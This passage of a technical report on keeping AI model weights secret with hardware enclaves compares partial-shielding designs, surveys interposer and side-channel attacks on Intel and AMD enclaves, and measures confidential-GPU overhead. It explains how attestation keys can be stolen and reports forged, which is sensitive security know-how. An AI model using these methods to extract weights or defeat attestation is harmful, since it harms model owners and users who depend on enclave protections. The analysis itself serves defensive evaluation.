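The evidence against the older designs is also less independent than it appears from the number of papers. Huang and colleagues list Ziqi Zhang and Yifeng Cai among the researchers behind ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak, and both researchers also worked on the 2023 benchmark. Researchers who publish an attack alongside a new defense have a reason to make earlier defenses look weak. But Zhang and colleagues released their code, so others can check the results. ArrowCloak's failure also suggests that researchers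 who can break defenses can still design insecure ones.

TEESlice has a stronger basis for security than the others because it exposes only public weights. An attack would have to go through the masks, the model's answers or the enclave itself. TensorShield and Amulet both leave private weights outside the enclave, though Amulet disguises them, and their security depends on no one finding a better attack.

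### Does the benchmark overstate the leak?

A defender of partial shielding could object that 500 queries are too few. An attacker facing full concealment learns almost nothing from so few labels, which makes every other design look bad by comparison. More queries would reduce the ratios. For example, if they raised the accuracy of a copy stolen from the fully concealed ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 20% to 80%, DarkneTZ's ratio for that model would fall from 4.4 to 1.1, even if the copy stolen from DarkneTZ didn't improve.

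This objection weakens the case for full concealment more than it helps partial shielding. The copies stolen from partially shielded models were already close to the originals, and more queries wouldn't make them worse. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 queries in one test, but they compared only TEESlice with full concealment, and found no significant difference. It is therefore unknown how quickly the older designs would lose their disadvantage with more queries.

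A stronger objection is that some developers train a model from scratch and never release a similar one. An attacker then has no public model to fill the gaps from or to match against the disguised weights. The benchmark is weak evidence about such models, and the disguises in particular might protect them much better.

The objection helps DarkneTZ less than it helps some other designs, because DarkneTZ hides only the layer that turns the model's features into categories. A public model trained on other categories presumably couldn't supply that layer, so the attacker must have learned most of it from the 500 labels. They could probably do the same against a model trained from scratch, because all the earlier layers are exposed.

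If a design doesn't mask the values that enter and leave the enclave, an attacker may also be able to use them to work out the hidden layers, as described earlier for Pelta. This method works just as well on a model trained from scratch.

### Pelta and the public first layers

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that Pelta would protect a fine-tuned model poorly, though they did not test it. Pelta hides fewer early layers than Serdab did in the benchmark. An attacker with the public base model also has an earlier version of the hidden layers, and Queyrut and colleagues did not account for this in their tests.

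In the Serdab experiments, the attacker replaced the first four layers of ResNet18 and VGG16 with public ones and trained the result on the few labels they had. The copies came within about six percentage points of the unshielded model's accuracy on all four image sets. The substitution worked less well on AlexNet, where accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points, and the ResNet34 copy reached only 30.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

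The researchers also measured how much of a model the enclave must hide, starting from the input, before transfer rates fall as low as they do under full concealment. In 17 of the 20 cases, the enclave had to hide the whole model. In the other three, it had to hide between 56% and 76% of the computation, far more than Pelta hides.

Pelta's attacker even has an advantage over the benchmark's attacker, who built adversarial examples entirely on the stolen copy. Pelta's attacker can read the real adjoint, so they need the public layers only for the last step of the calculation.

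This inference could be wrong. The benchmark included no image transformers, and Serdab's transfer rates are unknown. Federated training might also change the first layers enough to make the public version misleading.

A fairly simple experiment could settle the question. Researchers would repeat Queyrut and colleagues' attacks on models fine-tuned from a public base, but replace the random upsampling with that base model's first layers. They would then run the attacks again after training those layers to imitate the values that leave the enclave. For comparison, they would include models whose first layers were trained from random weights on private data alone.

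If the largest transformer's robust accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 stayed near the 99% measured in the original tests, hiding the first layers would be a much better defense than the benchmark suggests. If the fine-tuned models lost most of that robustness but the comparison models didn't, Pelta would be useful only to developers who can keep their first layers private from the start.

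## Does the enclave hold against the owner of the machine?

Nearly all of the designs above assume that nobody can see inside the enclave. That assumption is hardest to defend when the attacker owns the machine, as phone users, business customers and cloud operators do. An owner can replace the operating system, open the case and attach equipment to the memory. If doing so exposes the enclave's secrets, even a model that runs entirely inside the enclave is no safer than one without an enclave.

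In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks of this kind on server processors from Intel and AMD, using cheap or secondhand equipment.

### Recognizing encrypted values

A server processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The server keeps working, and the attacker can record or redirect the traffic passing through it.

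The recorded traffic is useful because the encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can't decrypt anything but can recognize a value they have seen before.

Suppose a program works through a secret key in small pieces, each with a value of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and stores them one at a time at the same memory address. An attacker who already knows the ciphertext for each of the four values at that address can identify each piece of the key when the program stores it.

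A dictionary only works for data with few possible values, and model weights have far too many. The standard cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight weights at 16-bit precision, and each block can take $2^{128}$ values. Cryptographic keys are just as random, but software often handles them in small pieces, so the attackers targeted the keys instead.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted this attack because they changed the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up this protection in its server version to increase the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The increase made room for large language models.

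### The three attacks

Tapping the memory can cost much less than its reputation suggested. Chuang and colleagues built a setup for less than $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring equipment. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had already spied on enclaves this way in 2020. Chuang and colleagues cite that work for a cost of about $170,000, which they consider a vast overestimate.

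| Attack | Processors attacked | Equipment | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation (DDR4 memory) | Interposer made from secondhand electronics | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, and AMD chips with SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Interposer costing less than €50 | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
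| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon, 5th generation, and AMD Zen 5 (DDR5) | Interposer and measuring equipment costing less than $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks that only record traffic. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, WireTap extracted its key within 45 minutes.

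Battering RAM also redirects memory traffic. Its interposer makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address they control. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack. According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD had released software fixes after BadRAM, the team's similar attack of 2024. One fix checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a cheap interposer for DDR4 memory can evade this kind of check.

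TEE.fail extended the attack to current hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, which presumably leaves out building the equipment. It says the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. That would be a real obstacle for a technician with brief access to someone else's server, but the machine's owner already has that control.

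### What a stolen attestation key is worth

A key broker, the server that releases a model's decryption key, can only use signed reports to check whether an enclave is real. On Intel's chips, trust in those reports depends on one key per machine, which an Intel-signed enclave keeps secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date. They could then sign any report they liked without running an enclave.

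A report forged with a stolen attestation key would pass every check in the normal release sequence. The signature leads back to Intel, and nobody has revoked the certificate because nobody knows about the theft. The attacker copies the broker's challenge and the approved measurements into the report and adds their own public key. The broker then uses that public key to encrypt the model's decryption key, so the attacker can recover it. Shielding only some of the model's layers doesn't help, because those layers normally reach the machine through the same exchange.

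The forged reports can come from any computer, so an attacker could buy one server, extract its key at home, and pose as an enclave somewhere else. A broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor could therefore be fooled with a key from the least protected one.

Chuang and colleagues did not try to steal a model's weights this way. Their closest test was an attack on BuilderNet, a blockchain service that uses Intel's enclaves, which showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets. Weights would probably be no harder to get, since the broker has no other way to recognize a real enclave.

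Protecting the attestation key better would not solve the problem, because an attacker can also read keys from the application's own enclave. Secret, a blockchain network that runs private programs in enclaves, shares one master key among all its machines. The researchers read a private key from Secret's enclave on one machine and used it to get the master key. An enclave that receives a model also has to hold a private key during the exchange, so the same attack might work on it.

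AMD's newest chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the software that manages virtual machines from reading their encrypted memory. It doesn't stop an interposer, because an interposer reads the data after it has left the processor. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a chip with this feature, even though the signing code was written to take the same time for every key.

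### Confidential GPUs depend on the CPU

None of the three attacks reads a GPU's memory. Lee and colleagues, who designed OTRO, treat that memory as trusted because it sits inside the same package as the GPU, where an interposer for ordinary memory modules can't reach it. The disagreement over whether the weights are encrypted there would therefore matter only if an attacker got inside the package.

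But the weights reach the GPU through the CPU's enclave, which also holds the key for the encrypted link between the two chips. An owner who breaks the CPU's enclave could take the weights before they get to the GPU.

A genuine GPU attestation also doesn't prove that the GPU is in the machine doing the work. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run two applications, including a front end for a language model, with no enclave protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. A broker that checks the CPU and the GPU separately can therefore approve a fake CPU enclave alongside a real GPU in another building. Preventing this requires a link between the two attestations that the attacker can't forge, even with the stolen CPU key.

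### Attacks that only need software

An intruder who gets in over the network can't install an interposer. The most worrying result for defending against such an intruder is the software-only attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which extracted the secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

The attack first runs code on AMD's security processor, the small built-in processor that manages keys and attestation, by exploiting a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware. It then exploits weak access controls on the chip's fuses, which store permanent secrets, to read the seed for the attestation key. AMD derives a separate key from this seed for each firmware version, so an attacker with the seed can presumably produce valid keys for newer versions too and pass off an insecure machine as an updated one. Milan chips date from 2021, and the result doesn't show that later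 generations have the same flaws. A broker could refuse Milan processors.

Flaws also appear in the software around the hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues the security firm found in a Meta service built on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Eight were severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees.

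One lesson from the Trail of Bits audit is never to trust data that the attestation measurement doesn't cover. For example, if the enclave reads an unmeasured settings file, the machine's owner could change the file without changing the attestation report. Meta was protecting messages rather than weights, but an enclave that loads a secret model could have the same weakness. Trail of Bits also describes how the issues it highlights were fixed, so the audit is evidence both of risk and that outside review is worth paying for.

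Enclaves on phones have had similar problems. *SGX.fail* cites hardware attacks on nearly every type of enclave, including several on TrustZone, which many phones use. It also notes that Intel's SGX has a procedure for restoring trust after a compromise, using updated microcode and new attestation keys, while TrustZone has no such procedure.

### What an intact enclave still reveals

The machine's owner may be able to see how long each step takes, which memory addresses the program uses, or when the ciphertext changes, all without breaking the encryption or stealing a key. How useful these side channels are depends on whether the owner wants the model's architecture, its inputs or its weights.

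An observer may be able to work out a neural network's architecture (how many layers it has and how large each one is) from its memory accesses and timing. The layers run in a fixed order, and each one reads its own stretch of memory and takes a time that depends on its size. The 2020 attack on the memory bus could record these patterns because the processor sends memory addresses unencrypted. Moon and colleagues raised a related concern about the NPU's interrupts in ASGARD.

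The memory access pattern normally doesn't reveal the weights, because a matrix multiplication reads the same addresses in the same order whatever numbers they contain. But knowing the architecture can help an attacker build a better surrogate, as in Zhang and colleagues' test on TEESlice. They considered it unrealistic for an attacker to know the architecture, but a side channel can reveal it.

TDXRay, an attack on Intel's TDX that Lee and colleagues describe, is the best-measured case of recovering the inputs to a language model in an enclave. It targets the tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into the short pieces of text the model works with. The tokenizer looks up characters and pairs of characters in tables. Once the attacker has worked out which address belongs to which entry, the sequence of addresses reveals the prompt. TDXRay reconstructed prompts with more than 90% similarity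 to the original text, across several families of models, while the memory stayed encrypted. The attack requires control of the host's software but no interposer.

The attack threatens only users' privacy, because recovering their prompts doesn't reveal the model. It is still relevant to protecting weights because it shows that a host can follow a TDX enclave's memory accesses in steps of 64 bytes. A transformer's layers reveal much less than its tokenizer because their memory accesses depend far less on the data. Lee and colleagues designed OTRO to hide the tokenizer's access pattern by keeping several shuffled copies of its tables, but the host can still see the prompt's length.

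The owner can also learn about the weights by watching for changes in the ciphertext. Weights don't change while a model runs, but the results it calculates from them do. Suppose a ReLU layer writes its results to the same place in memory for every input. If a whole block of results is zero, its ciphertext is always the same, so the owner can tell when those results are all zero. An owner who chooses the inputs can collect many such observations and learn a little about the weights from each one.

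At least one attack of this type has been reported, HyperTheft, which extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels in 2024, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The entry doesn't give the accuracy of the recovered weights or the size of the models, so it shows that the risk is real but not how large it is.

A CPU enclave writes its intermediate results to ordinary memory, where an interposer can record the ciphertext. A confidential GPU keeps them in its own memory, and Lee and colleagues say the host can't observe that memory or its access pattern. Running the whole model on a confidential GPU should therefore leak less about the weights than running the same layers in a CPU enclave, as long as the CPU's keys are safe.

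### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD don't dispute the attacks, but they say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption isn't designed to protect against physical interposers, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to assign the attacks a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel kept the same position after TEE.fail.

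AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no mitigations because the reported attack is outside its published threat model, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about TEE.fail. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks.

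That is fair to the engineers who wrote the threat model, but it doesn't help a developer who bought the product to keep weights from the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues note that the chips are designed for data centers and rely on the operator for physical security, yet many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a news report, blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among large and small companies that use enclaves.

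RAND's recommendation makes resistance to physical attack a condition for relying on an enclave. Intel and AMD say their current server enclaves don't provide this resistance by themselves, so guards and locks would have to.

### What could close the gap

The most direct remedy is to change the encryption with every write, as Intel's enclaves for personal computers did, so that the attacker can no longer recognize repeated values. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption, so existing servers can't get this protection through an update. The researchers call for more work on making the remedy practical at the scale of a server's memory, and expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

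Some existing features help against particular attacks. Intel's memory encryption has an integrity mode that detects altered data, available on 5th-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It doesn't stop a TEE.fail attacker from reading memory traffic, because that attacker alters nothing. AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses at startup and includes the result in the attestation report, so a broker can at least refuse machines that skipped the check.

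Other proposals accept that the chip is vulnerable and try to keep attackers from physically reaching it. *TEE Anchor* notes that a cloud provider's guarded data center is more resistant than other locations, because an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself, and proposes that organizations endorse particular machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) has a similar aim for confidential virtual machines, and Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are already introducing location checks.

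They also describe a stricter version, in which the broker accepts only individually listed processors in secure locations. Intel says a platform's owner can support this by identifying the certificates of the machines it controls. A key extracted from a server at home would then be useless, because that server isn't on the list. However, the list doesn't prevent attacks on approved machines. The developer also has to trust whoever vouches for the location, usually the operator, so the enclave no longer removes the need to trust the operator.

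Revocation limits the damage only after someone notices the theft. TEE.fail's forged reports come from a machine with no record of compromise, and Intel has no reason to revoke that machine's key if the attacker keeps the theft secret. Revocation also can't recover weights that the broker has already released. A developer could reduce the risk by releasing keys for short periods and to few machines, but the attacker needs only one successful release.

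### How far each developer can rely on the enclave

The evidence for an enclave is strongest against an intruder in the developer's own systems. Such an intruder has no physical access to the hardware, which rules out all three interposer attacks. Anthropic designed its trusted loader for a similar situation. The remaining risks are old processors, flaws in the enclave's software and side channels that the host can observe. Developers can reduce the first two by refusing vulnerable chips and paying for an audit. A useful test would give an outside team several months to extract the weights, with administrator rights on a current server that has a confidential GPU. If the team succeeded on fully updated hardware, the case for relying on the enclave would be much weaker.

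In a cloud operator's data center, a guarded site and a list of approved processors make the enclave useful protection against other customers and most individual employees. They don't stop the operator itself, which hires the guards, controls the kernel and can open the server. The developer is relying on contracts and reputation for protection against a deliberate attack by the operator. That would change if an operator installed processors with fresh encryption on every write, and outside researchers with full physical access failed to obtain a key from them.

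A vendor whose model runs on a business customer's premises is in the weakest position. The customer controls the server and its kernel and has as much time as it wants, and the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000. A location check would only confirm that the machine is in the customer's building. On current server chips, an enclave will deter casual copying and give the vendor a clear case in court if the customer breaks into it. It shouldn't be the only protection for a model that would be very valuable or dangerous in the wrong hands. The same test of new processors would be more urgent here, because only the customer guards the machine.

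There is less evidence about phones. The interposers above fit server memory slots, but phone memory is usually soldered in place, so the results don't carry over directly. However, TrustZone and the hypervisor that ASGARD extends leave the memory unencrypted, so an attacker who tapped it could read the weights without a dictionary or a key. An enclave is therefore reasonable protection against users who only jailbreak their phones, but not against a skilled attacker with laboratory equipment. Every phone with the same model holds the same weights, so one such attacker could expose the weights for all of those phones.

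Researchers could measure how much harder soldered memory makes an attack by trying to read a known model from phones running TZ-LLM or ASGARD, once through software and once through the memory chips. They could then repeat the hardware test on a phone with Arm's planned memory encryption. If that encryption is also deterministic, it would prevent an attacker from simply reading the weights but might leave the keys exposed, as on servers.

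## What concealment costs in speed, memory and hardware

The main reason to leave some of a model's layers exposed is the overhead of concealing all of them. In data centers, that overhead is now only a few percent for many workloads. On phones and laptops, it depends mostly on whether the enclave can use the device's accelerator.

### Older enclaves without a GPU

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which running a whole model in a CPU enclave made it up to 50 times slower. In their own test, on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and an NVIDIA GTX 1080 graphics card, the fully concealed models ran on the CPU alone. The table shows how many images each setup classified per second. The TEESlice ranges cover four sets of images.

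| Model | Whole model in the enclave | TEESlice | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.56 | 41.29–85.79 | 495.27 |
| ResNet18 | 7.67 | 46.63–65.24 | 288.56 |
| VGG16 | 1.55 | 42.34–72.80 | 103.10 |

Full concealment made the models 38 to 76 times slower. Zhang and colleagues treat 30 images per second as the minimum for a real-time service. TEESlice always exceeded that rate, while full concealment never came close to it.

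TEESlice was reported to be 18 times faster on average than full concealment. VGG16, the slowest model inside the enclave, raised that average considerably. For the other two models, TEESlice was about 8 times faster on average. Compared with no protection, TEESlice slowed VGG16 by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 and AlexNet by a factor of 6 to 12.

TEESlice spent only 3% of its running time on the graphics card. The enclave spent 40% of the time on the private slices and 21% on non-linear steps such as ReLU, and moving data between the enclave and the card took the remaining 36%. A faster graphics card would therefore barely speed up TEESlice, although it would greatly speed up an unprotected model.

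### Memory and speed on phones

According to Moon and colleagues, TrustZone's secure world has 10 to 32 MB of memory on a typical device. A 500 MB vision transformer would need at least 15 times that much, and an 8-billion-parameter language model at 8 bits per weight would need at least 250 times as much. Pelta needs an estimated 15.16 MB for ViT-L/16, which would fit on devices in the upper part of the range.

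This limit is partly the manufacturer's choice, and TZ-LLM avoids it by resizing the protected area. Sun and colleagues say they expanded the enclaves on their two TensorShield test boards, to 64 MB on one and 32 MB on the other. An app developer usually can't change this setting on a customer's phone, so results from enlarged enclaves may not carry over to phones already on sale.

Speed depends on the accelerator. On TZ-LLM's Rockchip board, the NPU cut the time to process a 512-token prompt from 164 seconds to about 13.

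ASGARD, which also lets the enclave use the NPU, runs on a similar chip, the RK3588S. Its remaining overhead comes mainly from interrupts, because the phone has to leave the enclave each time the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support. Moon and colleagues rearranged the work so that SSD-MobileNetV1, a small object detector, needed 2 of these exits instead of 13. The protected model then ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected one. This was their best result, and it suggests that the overhead can be close to zero. It doesn't show that concealment speeds a model up, because an unprotected model would presumably also benefit from fewer interrupts.

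TensorShield is for devices whose enclave can't use the accelerator. Sun and colleagues compared it with Occlumency, which runs every layer in the enclave on the CPU, and GroupCover, which disguises the weights so that a GPU can use them. They ran ResNet18 on a HiKey960, a development board with a phone processor from 2017 or so, and measured the time per image:

| Image size | Occlumency | GroupCover | TensorShield |
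|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s |
| 128 × 128 | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s |
| 224 × 224 | 3.821 s | ran out of enclave memory | 0.863 s |

For the smallest images, disguising the weights took three times as long as running the whole model in the enclave, as Occlumency does. Masking the values that passed between the enclave and the GPU took 0.403 seconds alone, more than Occlumency's total time. Using the GPU therefore doesn't always save time, especially on a phone with a weak GPU, so TensorShield chooses between the GPU and the enclave.

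TensorShield's advantage over Occlumency also depends on the model. On the largest images, it was 16.9 times faster with VGG16 but only 1.7 times faster with MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. A developer who already uses a small, efficient model has less to gain from partial shielding.

On the HiKey960, TensorShield used 70% less energy than Occlumency on average, and only 7% more than running the unprotected model on the GPU.

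### What it costs to disguise the weights

Amulet avoids most of the data transfers that slow down TEESlice. Mao and colleagues tested it on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super. Models protected with Amulet ran 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than unprotected models, and 8 to 9 times faster than models run entirely in the enclave. The slowdown relative to unprotected models stayed at about 2.9 times for every size of GPT-2. These results don't show how Amulet would perform on a phone.

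These figures exclude the time spent preparing fresh masks for each query, which the device can do while idle. For the smallest GPT-2, preparing the masks took 0.72 seconds per query, after an initial 4.5 seconds to disguise the model. The tests used GPT-2 only to classify text, which takes one pass through the model, whereas writing an answer takes one pass per token. If each pass needed fresh masks that took as long to prepare, a 200-token answer would require more than two minutes of preparation.

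Amulet also makes the stored model larger, because each ReLU step needs several large matrices. ResNet-18 grew by about 30%, from 43 to 56 MB, and ResNet-152 tripled, from 223 to 677 MB. The disguised model is stored in ordinary memory, so the enclave's memory limit doesn't apply, but the added size could still be a problem for downloads or for phones with little free storage.

Mao and colleagues report ArrowCloak's speed only in relative terms, as about 1.5 times slower than TSQP, an earlier disguise for models with low-precision weights. In their own tests, TSQP was about 2.2 times slower than Amulet, so ArrowCloak's stronger disguise probably slows the model substantially.

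### Where a data center loses time

On a confidential GPU, the calculations themselves take about as long as usual. The overhead comes from starting them and moving data.

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead on a server with an Intel Xeon 6767P and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each test with protection on and off, using the same machine, disks and model files. They work at Confidential.ai, which is independent of NVIDIA but, like NVIDIA, presumably benefits if the overhead looks small.

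To produce each token, the CPU sends the GPU a long series of small jobs. In confidential mode, starting one job takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the command is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program with 181 such jobs per token, so the extra 12 microseconds per job should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose by 3.7 milliseconds, from 2.64 to 6.36. They attribute the whole increase to starting jobs, but 12 microseconds per job explains only about 60% of it. However, they call that figure a minimum, and measured about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode.

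NVIDIA's CUDA graphs reduce this slowdown by letting the CPU record a series of jobs and launch them all with one command. When the whole step was recorded this way, its time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or 4%. Real serving software usually records the step in pieces, so some of the slowdown remains.

A second delay occurs after each token, when the CPU reads the result back from the GPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during this transfer. In confidential mode, the transfer blocks the software that schedules the GPU's work, so the GPU waits. A software patch fixes this by moving the transfer to a separate worker.

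Encrypted transfers from the CPU to the GPU are also slower. They ran at 3.5 GB per second in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, loading 100 GB of weights takes 10 to 29 seconds instead of 2. The weights then stay on the GPU, so the delay matters little unless the server has to swap models often or the model is too large to keep there.

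### One GPU

Asad and Grunseid measured throughput and time to first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer begins. They tested Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that can't overlap work on successive tokens even without protection, and Qwen3-8B, which can. Qwen3-8B ran on standard serving software without the patch. The table shows the results without and with protection:

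| Model | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 16 | 1,195 → 1,161 | 1,058 → 1,114 ms |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 32 | 1,930 → 1,884 | 718 → 778 ms |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 64 | 2,637 → 2,592 | 1,421 → 1,454 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched | 64 | 11,137 → 6,805 | 259 → 409 ms |

Nemotron lost 1.7% to 2.8% of its throughput, and its users waited 2% to 8% longer for the first token. Qwen3-8B lost 39% of its throughput, and its users waited 58% longer. A developer with 1,000 GPUs would need more than 600 extra GPUs to make up for a 39% loss.

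With the patch, the loss on a third model, Qwen2.5-72B, was at most 0.6% at every load from 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%. The patch was not yet standard in the main serving software, so a developer who switches on confidential mode without it could get the 39% loss and wrongly blame the hardware.

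### Several GPUs

Encryption also slows the exchanges between GPUs that share a model. Asad and Grunseid report that the data rate for the most common type of exchange fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. That is a drop of 16%, although their table lists it as 10%. Software can't remove this slowdown, but it can reduce the number of exchanges.

They tested this with MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on all eight GPUs. With 32 simultaneous requests and 1,024-token prompts, the loss depended heavily on the length of the answer:

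| Answer length | Tokens per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 → 1,456 | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 → 2,068 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 → 2,372 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,531 → 2,504 | 1.1% |

Encryption slows prompt reading the most, because that step requires large exchanges between GPUs. A longer answer spreads the delay over more tokens. Each row comes from a single run, which can be off by about two percentage points. Asad and Grunseid repeated the last test five times in each of two sessions and got median losses of 2.8% and 3.6%, so the 1.1% result was probably low by chance.

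Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. With 2,048-token answers, there was no measurable loss for up to 8 simultaneous requests and a loss of about 5% for 64 or more.

How the developer divides the model among GPUs matters most for long prompts with short answers. When two GPUs shared each attention layer of MiniMax-M2.7, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. On Qwen3.5-397B, where each GPU ran the attention layers by itself, the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

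### NVIDIA's figures and the older Hopper generation

NVIDIA advertises inference at "up to 98%" of normal speed. As the vendor, it has an interest in a good result, but its figures are similar to Asad and Grunseid's. It tested Qwen3.5-397B on an HGX B300, a server with a newer version of the Blackwell GPU, using patched software and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. The average loss over all 14 tests was 3.9%, so a typical result is closer to 96% of normal speed than 98%.

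NVIDIA names the same two causes, slower launches and slower transfers between the CPU and GPU, and says that launches usually matter more.

An earlier benchmark of Hopper, the previous generation, measured a loss of under 7% for most language-model queries. The models and software differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether Blackwell improved on Hopper. But all three sets of results suggest that, with suitable software, a data center can conceal a whole language model while losing a few percent of its throughput.

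### How the designs compare

The last column but one gives the running time relative to the same model without protection, so 2 means twice as slow.

| Hardware | Model | What the enclave protects | Relative time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, SGX | VGG16 | Whole model | 67 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Desktop, SGX and GPU | VGG16 | Private slices (TEESlice) | 1.4–2.4 | Zhang and colleagues, its designers |
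| Laptop, SGX and GPU | GPT-2 | Inputs and outputs, with all weights disguised (Amulet) | 2.9 | Mao and colleagues, its designers |
| HiKey960 board | ResNet18, smallest images | About 8% of the weights (TensorShield) | Unknown, but 2.4 times faster than full concealment | Sun and colleagues, its designers |
| Rockchip RK3588S | SSD-MobileNetV1 | Whole model (ASGARD) | 0.99 | Moon and colleagues, its designers |
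| One B200, unpatched | Qwen3-8B | Whole model | 1.5–1.6 | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched | Qwen2.5-72B | Whole model | 1.01 (median) | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | Whole model | 1.03 | Asad and Grunseid |
| HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | Whole model | 1.01–1.08 | NVIDIA, the vendor |

The results in the table aren't directly comparable. The desktop, laptop and phone tests timed single inputs, while the data center tests measured throughput with many requests at once, which hides fixed delays. The unprotected models also ran on very different hardware. A protected model that runs three times slower than an unprotected one on a fast graphics card may still be faster than an unprotected model on a phone. The designs also differ in security. ASGARD, for example, doesn't encrypt memory.

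The phone results are the least certain, because they come from each design's own developers and mostly involve small image classifiers. An independent team could run the same language model on one current phone in three ways: unprotected, partially shielded, and entirely inside an enclave that can use the NPU. If full concealment added only a few percent overhead in that test too, partial shielding would be useful mainly on older devices.

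### Costs other than speed

Concealing a whole model in a data center requires a processor that supports confidential virtual machines and a GPU with confidential mode, so a developer with older servers has to replace them or rent new ones. Confidential mode takes up little GPU memory; Asad and Grunseid found that it reserved 700 MB of a B200's 183 GB. On phones, ASGARD works only if the phone can reset the NPU and restrict its memory access. Moon and colleagues noted in 2025 that no hardware with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture was available yet.

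Confidential mode also makes it harder to spread a model over several servers. Network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Many developers process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, which requires fast transfers between the two groups. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how this setup performs in confidential mode, so their results may understate the overhead for the largest services. A new standard called TDISP would let confidential virtual machines use network cards and GPUs directly, but the hardware and drivers Asad and Grunseid tested didn't support it yet.

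NVIDIA notes that attestation normally happens only once, at startup, so it adds little delay once a model is running. But someone has to run the key broker and update its list of approved software with every release. If the broker or the vendor's attestation service fails, new servers can't get the key they need to start.

The restrictions on timers and profiling also make engineers' work harder. Software that tests several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest may pick a slow one. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a debug mode to time individual jobs, which slowed the GPU. In one early test, leftovers from a previous run made a 2% loss look like 16%, so they later restarted the server before every measurement.

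Training in an enclave would keep readable weights even from the model's owner, but an enclave slows training more than it slows running the finished model. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that a training step took 13% longer in an enclave for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. The slowdown for the 41-billion-parameter model rose to 24% with 8-bit numbers, which developers use to speed up training.

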